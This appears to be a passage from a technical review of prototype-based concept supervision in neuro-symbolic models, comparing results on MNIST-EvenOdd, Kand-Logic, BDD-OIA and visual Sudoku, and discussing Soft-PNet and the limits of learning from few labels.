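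On MNIST-EvenOdd, the large spread for the pretrained backbone suggests that some runs kept the right digits and others fell into a shortcut. Once pretraining ends, nothing in the loss refers to the labelled images any more, so training on sums can overwrite what the backbone has learned. Other ways of using the same ten labels support this explanation:

| Use of the ten labelled digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
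|---|---|---|---|
| During training on sums only | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Pretraining only | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining and training on sums | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Alternating with sums, epoch by epoch | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Continuing to use the labels helped a lot, and with Semantic Loss the alternating schedule performed almost as well as prototypes. But only prototypes worked well with all three systems. They also remained stable as the number of images without concept labels grew, whereas the ordinary models varied widely.

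On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototype models also used a different convolutional network from the baselines, so some of the gap could come from the network rather than the prototypes.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also compared prototypes with labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training set. If all training pairs are equally common, this takes 3,360 labelled digits, whereas the prototypes take ten. In principle, the labels for 4 and 9 determine all the other digits, but DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of only 0.01. A model that recognised only the 4s and 9s would have scored 0.2, so training evidently failed to fit even the labelled concepts. Adding an entropy term raised the score to 0.96, the same as with prototypes.

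### Why shapes and colours were easier

Pretraining did almost as well as prototypes on Kand-Logic, where red squares look much alike, so an example and its altered copies cover most of what the network will encounter. Handwritten digits vary more, so ten of them are a weaker basis for recognising the rest.

The pretrained model also had help from its architecture. A detector cut out each figure, and separate networks then predicted shape and colour. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested these choices with DeepProbLog:

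| Model | Concept F1, one network for shape and colour | Concept F1, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Labels during training only | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Pretrained backbone | 0.58 | 0.91 |

All these models processed each figure separately. Giving shape and colour their own networks had no effect without concept labels, but with pretraining it raised concept F1 by 0.33. Part of the pretrained model's gain over the plain baseline (0.91 against 0.25) therefore depends on this separation, which comparing only those two scores would hide.

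Prototypes had a larger advantage on the final labels, with a label F1 of 0.99 compared with 0.80 for the best pretrained model. The 0.99 is surprisingly high because each example requires 18 readings of shape or colour, and if 6% of readings were wrong independently, only a third of examples would be completely correct. Most of the remaining errors must therefore leave the label unchanged. The detector may, for example, list the figures in a different order from the annotations, which would lower the concept score without changing the rule's output.

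### Why street scenes remain difficult

Prototypes doubled concept F1 on BDD-OIA, but only from 0.08 to 0.16. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, the gain is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The fall in collapse from 0.82 to 0.35 is much clearer.

Even 0.16 is poor, since a model that reported every concept in every frame would score about 0.20. We calculated that figure from the concept frequencies Andolfi and Giunchiglia list for the training frames, assuming the test frames are similar. Prototypes also lowered label F1 from 0.61 to 0.41. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the baselines' better label scores to unbalanced data, which rewards models that often predict a concept is absent.

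The driving concepts don't form neat clusters. Annotators marked a pedestrian only if they caused the car to stop. When a red light was also stopping the car, annotators left out people crossing the same street, so two very similar frames can have opposite labels. Some frames are labelled "rider" although the rider has already moved out of the way, because the annotation depends on earlier moments in the video, which the model doesn't receive as its input is a single frame.

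Averaging also works poorly for these concepts. Each of the 21 concepts has one prototype for "present" and one for "absent", and the absent prototype for "pedestrian" has to represent empty roads, traffic jams and every other scene without a pedestrian. The model computes one feature vector for the whole frame, so differences in traffic or road layout can affect it more than the presence of a pedestrian does. Three of the concepts appear in fewer than 1% of training frames, so a representative set of examples is hard to collect.

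These features came from the detector pretrained on everyday photographs and driving scenes, so a large pretrained backbone doesn't by itself make a few labels sufficient. DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of about 0.60 on features from the same kind of detector when it had concept labels for the whole training set. The experiments differ in architecture, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 126 labelled frames are probably too few.

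### Searching among the answers that fit the rules

In September 2026, Galván-López and colleagues introduced Soft-PNet, which uses prototypes to choose among concept assignments that already satisfy the rules. It needs one labelled example, or anchor, per concept, and random alterations of the anchor supply a few more images. Training has four main steps:

1. Before training, a program lists assignments that fit the rules, such as all 100 digit pairs with their sums or all 288 valid four-by-four Sudoku boards.
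2. For each training example, it keeps the assignments that give the right label and scores them with the prototypes.
3. A Metropolis search, a standard random search method, proposes changes to these assignments. It always accepts a better score and sometimes a worse one.
4. The network learns to match the concept probabilities implied by the best assignments, while a second loss keeps the anchors well separated.

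Suppose two images show a 3 and a 7, and their label is the sum, 10. The prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 2, and the second a probability of 0.4 of being a 7 and 0.2 of being an 8. The pairs (3, 7) and (2, 8) both fit the label, but the correct pair scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the other scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The search would accept a move from (3, 7) to (2, 8) with probability 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5.

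Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with a similar search guided only by the network's own predictions, and with prototypes trained through Semantic Loss. The table gives concept accuracy in per cent over ten runs:

| Task | Search without anchors | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 96.4 ± 6.3 |
| Visual Sudoku | 31.8 ± 16.0 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
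| Kand-Logic | Not applicable | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 2.2 |

In this version of visual Sudoku, full boards are labelled only as valid or invalid, so all 24 ways of renaming the four digits fit the labels equally well. The anchors remove that ambiguity, but the rises from 27% to 96% and from 32% to 99% also reflect a change of image network, since the search without anchors used an older architecture.

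An ablation on Sudoku partly separates these effects. With Soft-PNet's own network but no anchors to guide the search, digit accuracy was still 90.0%. Guiding the search raised it to 98.6%. If errors were independent, this would increase the chance of reading all 16 digits on a board correctly from 19% to 80%. Keeping only one candidate assignment per board reduced digit accuracy to 73.0%, probably because there were then no alternatives to early mistakes.

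Soft-PNet's lead over ordinary prototypes is also uncertain. On MNIST-EvenOdd it scored 96.4% against 85.4% for ordinary prototypes, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for prototypes with Semantic Loss. On the other two tasks the scores were practically the same. The clearer benefits are that developers don't have to design a new logical loss for each task, and that training takes about half as long per epoch on Sudoku. The stored assignments have to represent the possible answers well, which is harder for large tasks. Galván-López and colleagues left BDD-OIA for future work.

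### Missing examples and missing clusters

If only one concept has no labelled example, the remaining cluster should get its name by elimination, provided that the clusters are separate. The model still needs a prototype for that concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia set this prototype to the average of the known prototypes plus random noise, which requires at least two labelled concepts in the group.

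On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two. If the prototype for an unlabelled concept such as triangles is placed at random, it may be far from the triangles, and many of them may be closer to the prototype for squares. Placing the new prototype closer to the known ones worked better on MNIST-EvenOdd. There, even two labelled images gave better concepts than no labels, perhaps because the sums help to determine the remaining digits. The Kand-Logic rule can't determine which of two unlabelled colours is which, since swapping them never changes the label.

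A concept can also have a labelled example but span several clusters. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without. If the features separate the two forms, a label on one example covers only that form, and an average of both may lie closer to another digit. Developers could give each form its own prototype, but they would need another label.

Mixed clusters are worse. If a cluster contains 80% 3s and 20% 5s, naming it after one randomly chosen image gives it the wrong name a fifth of the time. A majority vote among five images reduces this risk to about 6%, but the 5s are still misread as 3s. And if the features group pedestrians with zebra crossings, labelling a pedestrian can cause the crossings to be named "pedestrian" too.

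### Few labels on features from larger models

Neither Andolfi and Giunchiglia nor Galván-López and colleagues combined prototypes with CLIP or DINO features. Both groups trained small networks on the digit and shape tasks. The BLIP experiments in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* are closer to a test of web-scale features, though they involved fine-tuning the whole model and used no prototypes. BLIP recognised 99.9% of cards in a deck with superhero pictures pasted over ordinary cards, using one label per card.

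Embed2Sym had as much trouble naming clusters of cards as clusters of leaves. One variant fine-tuned an ImageNet backbone on card labels and obtained clear clusters, but discarded the names and used a solver to recover them from the winners of the games. The researchers had to accept the best answer the solver found within 60 seconds. One labelled card from each cluster would have supplied the names.

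The number of labels a concept needs also depends on how clearly the features represent it. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a model to divide Clevr scenes into objects and reconstruct the image, with concept labels for only some scenes. Labels for 700 of the 70,000 scenes gave 88% accuracy for size, 84% for material and 71% for shape, but only 22% for colour, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight colours. Those 700 scenes contain many examples of every colour, so the low accuracy was not due to a colour missing from the labelled scenes. Colour accuracy reached 79% only when 15% of the scenes had labels.

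Tiwari and colleagues also tested their model on photographs of skin lesions and report that, with 1% of the labels, it outperformed DINOv2 when the type of image changed. Dividing each photograph into two parts, intended for the lesion and the background, raised diagnostic accuracy from 49.5% to 67.7% with the same 1% of labels. With 75% of the labels, the model was more accurate without this division, at 90.0% compared with 76.5%.
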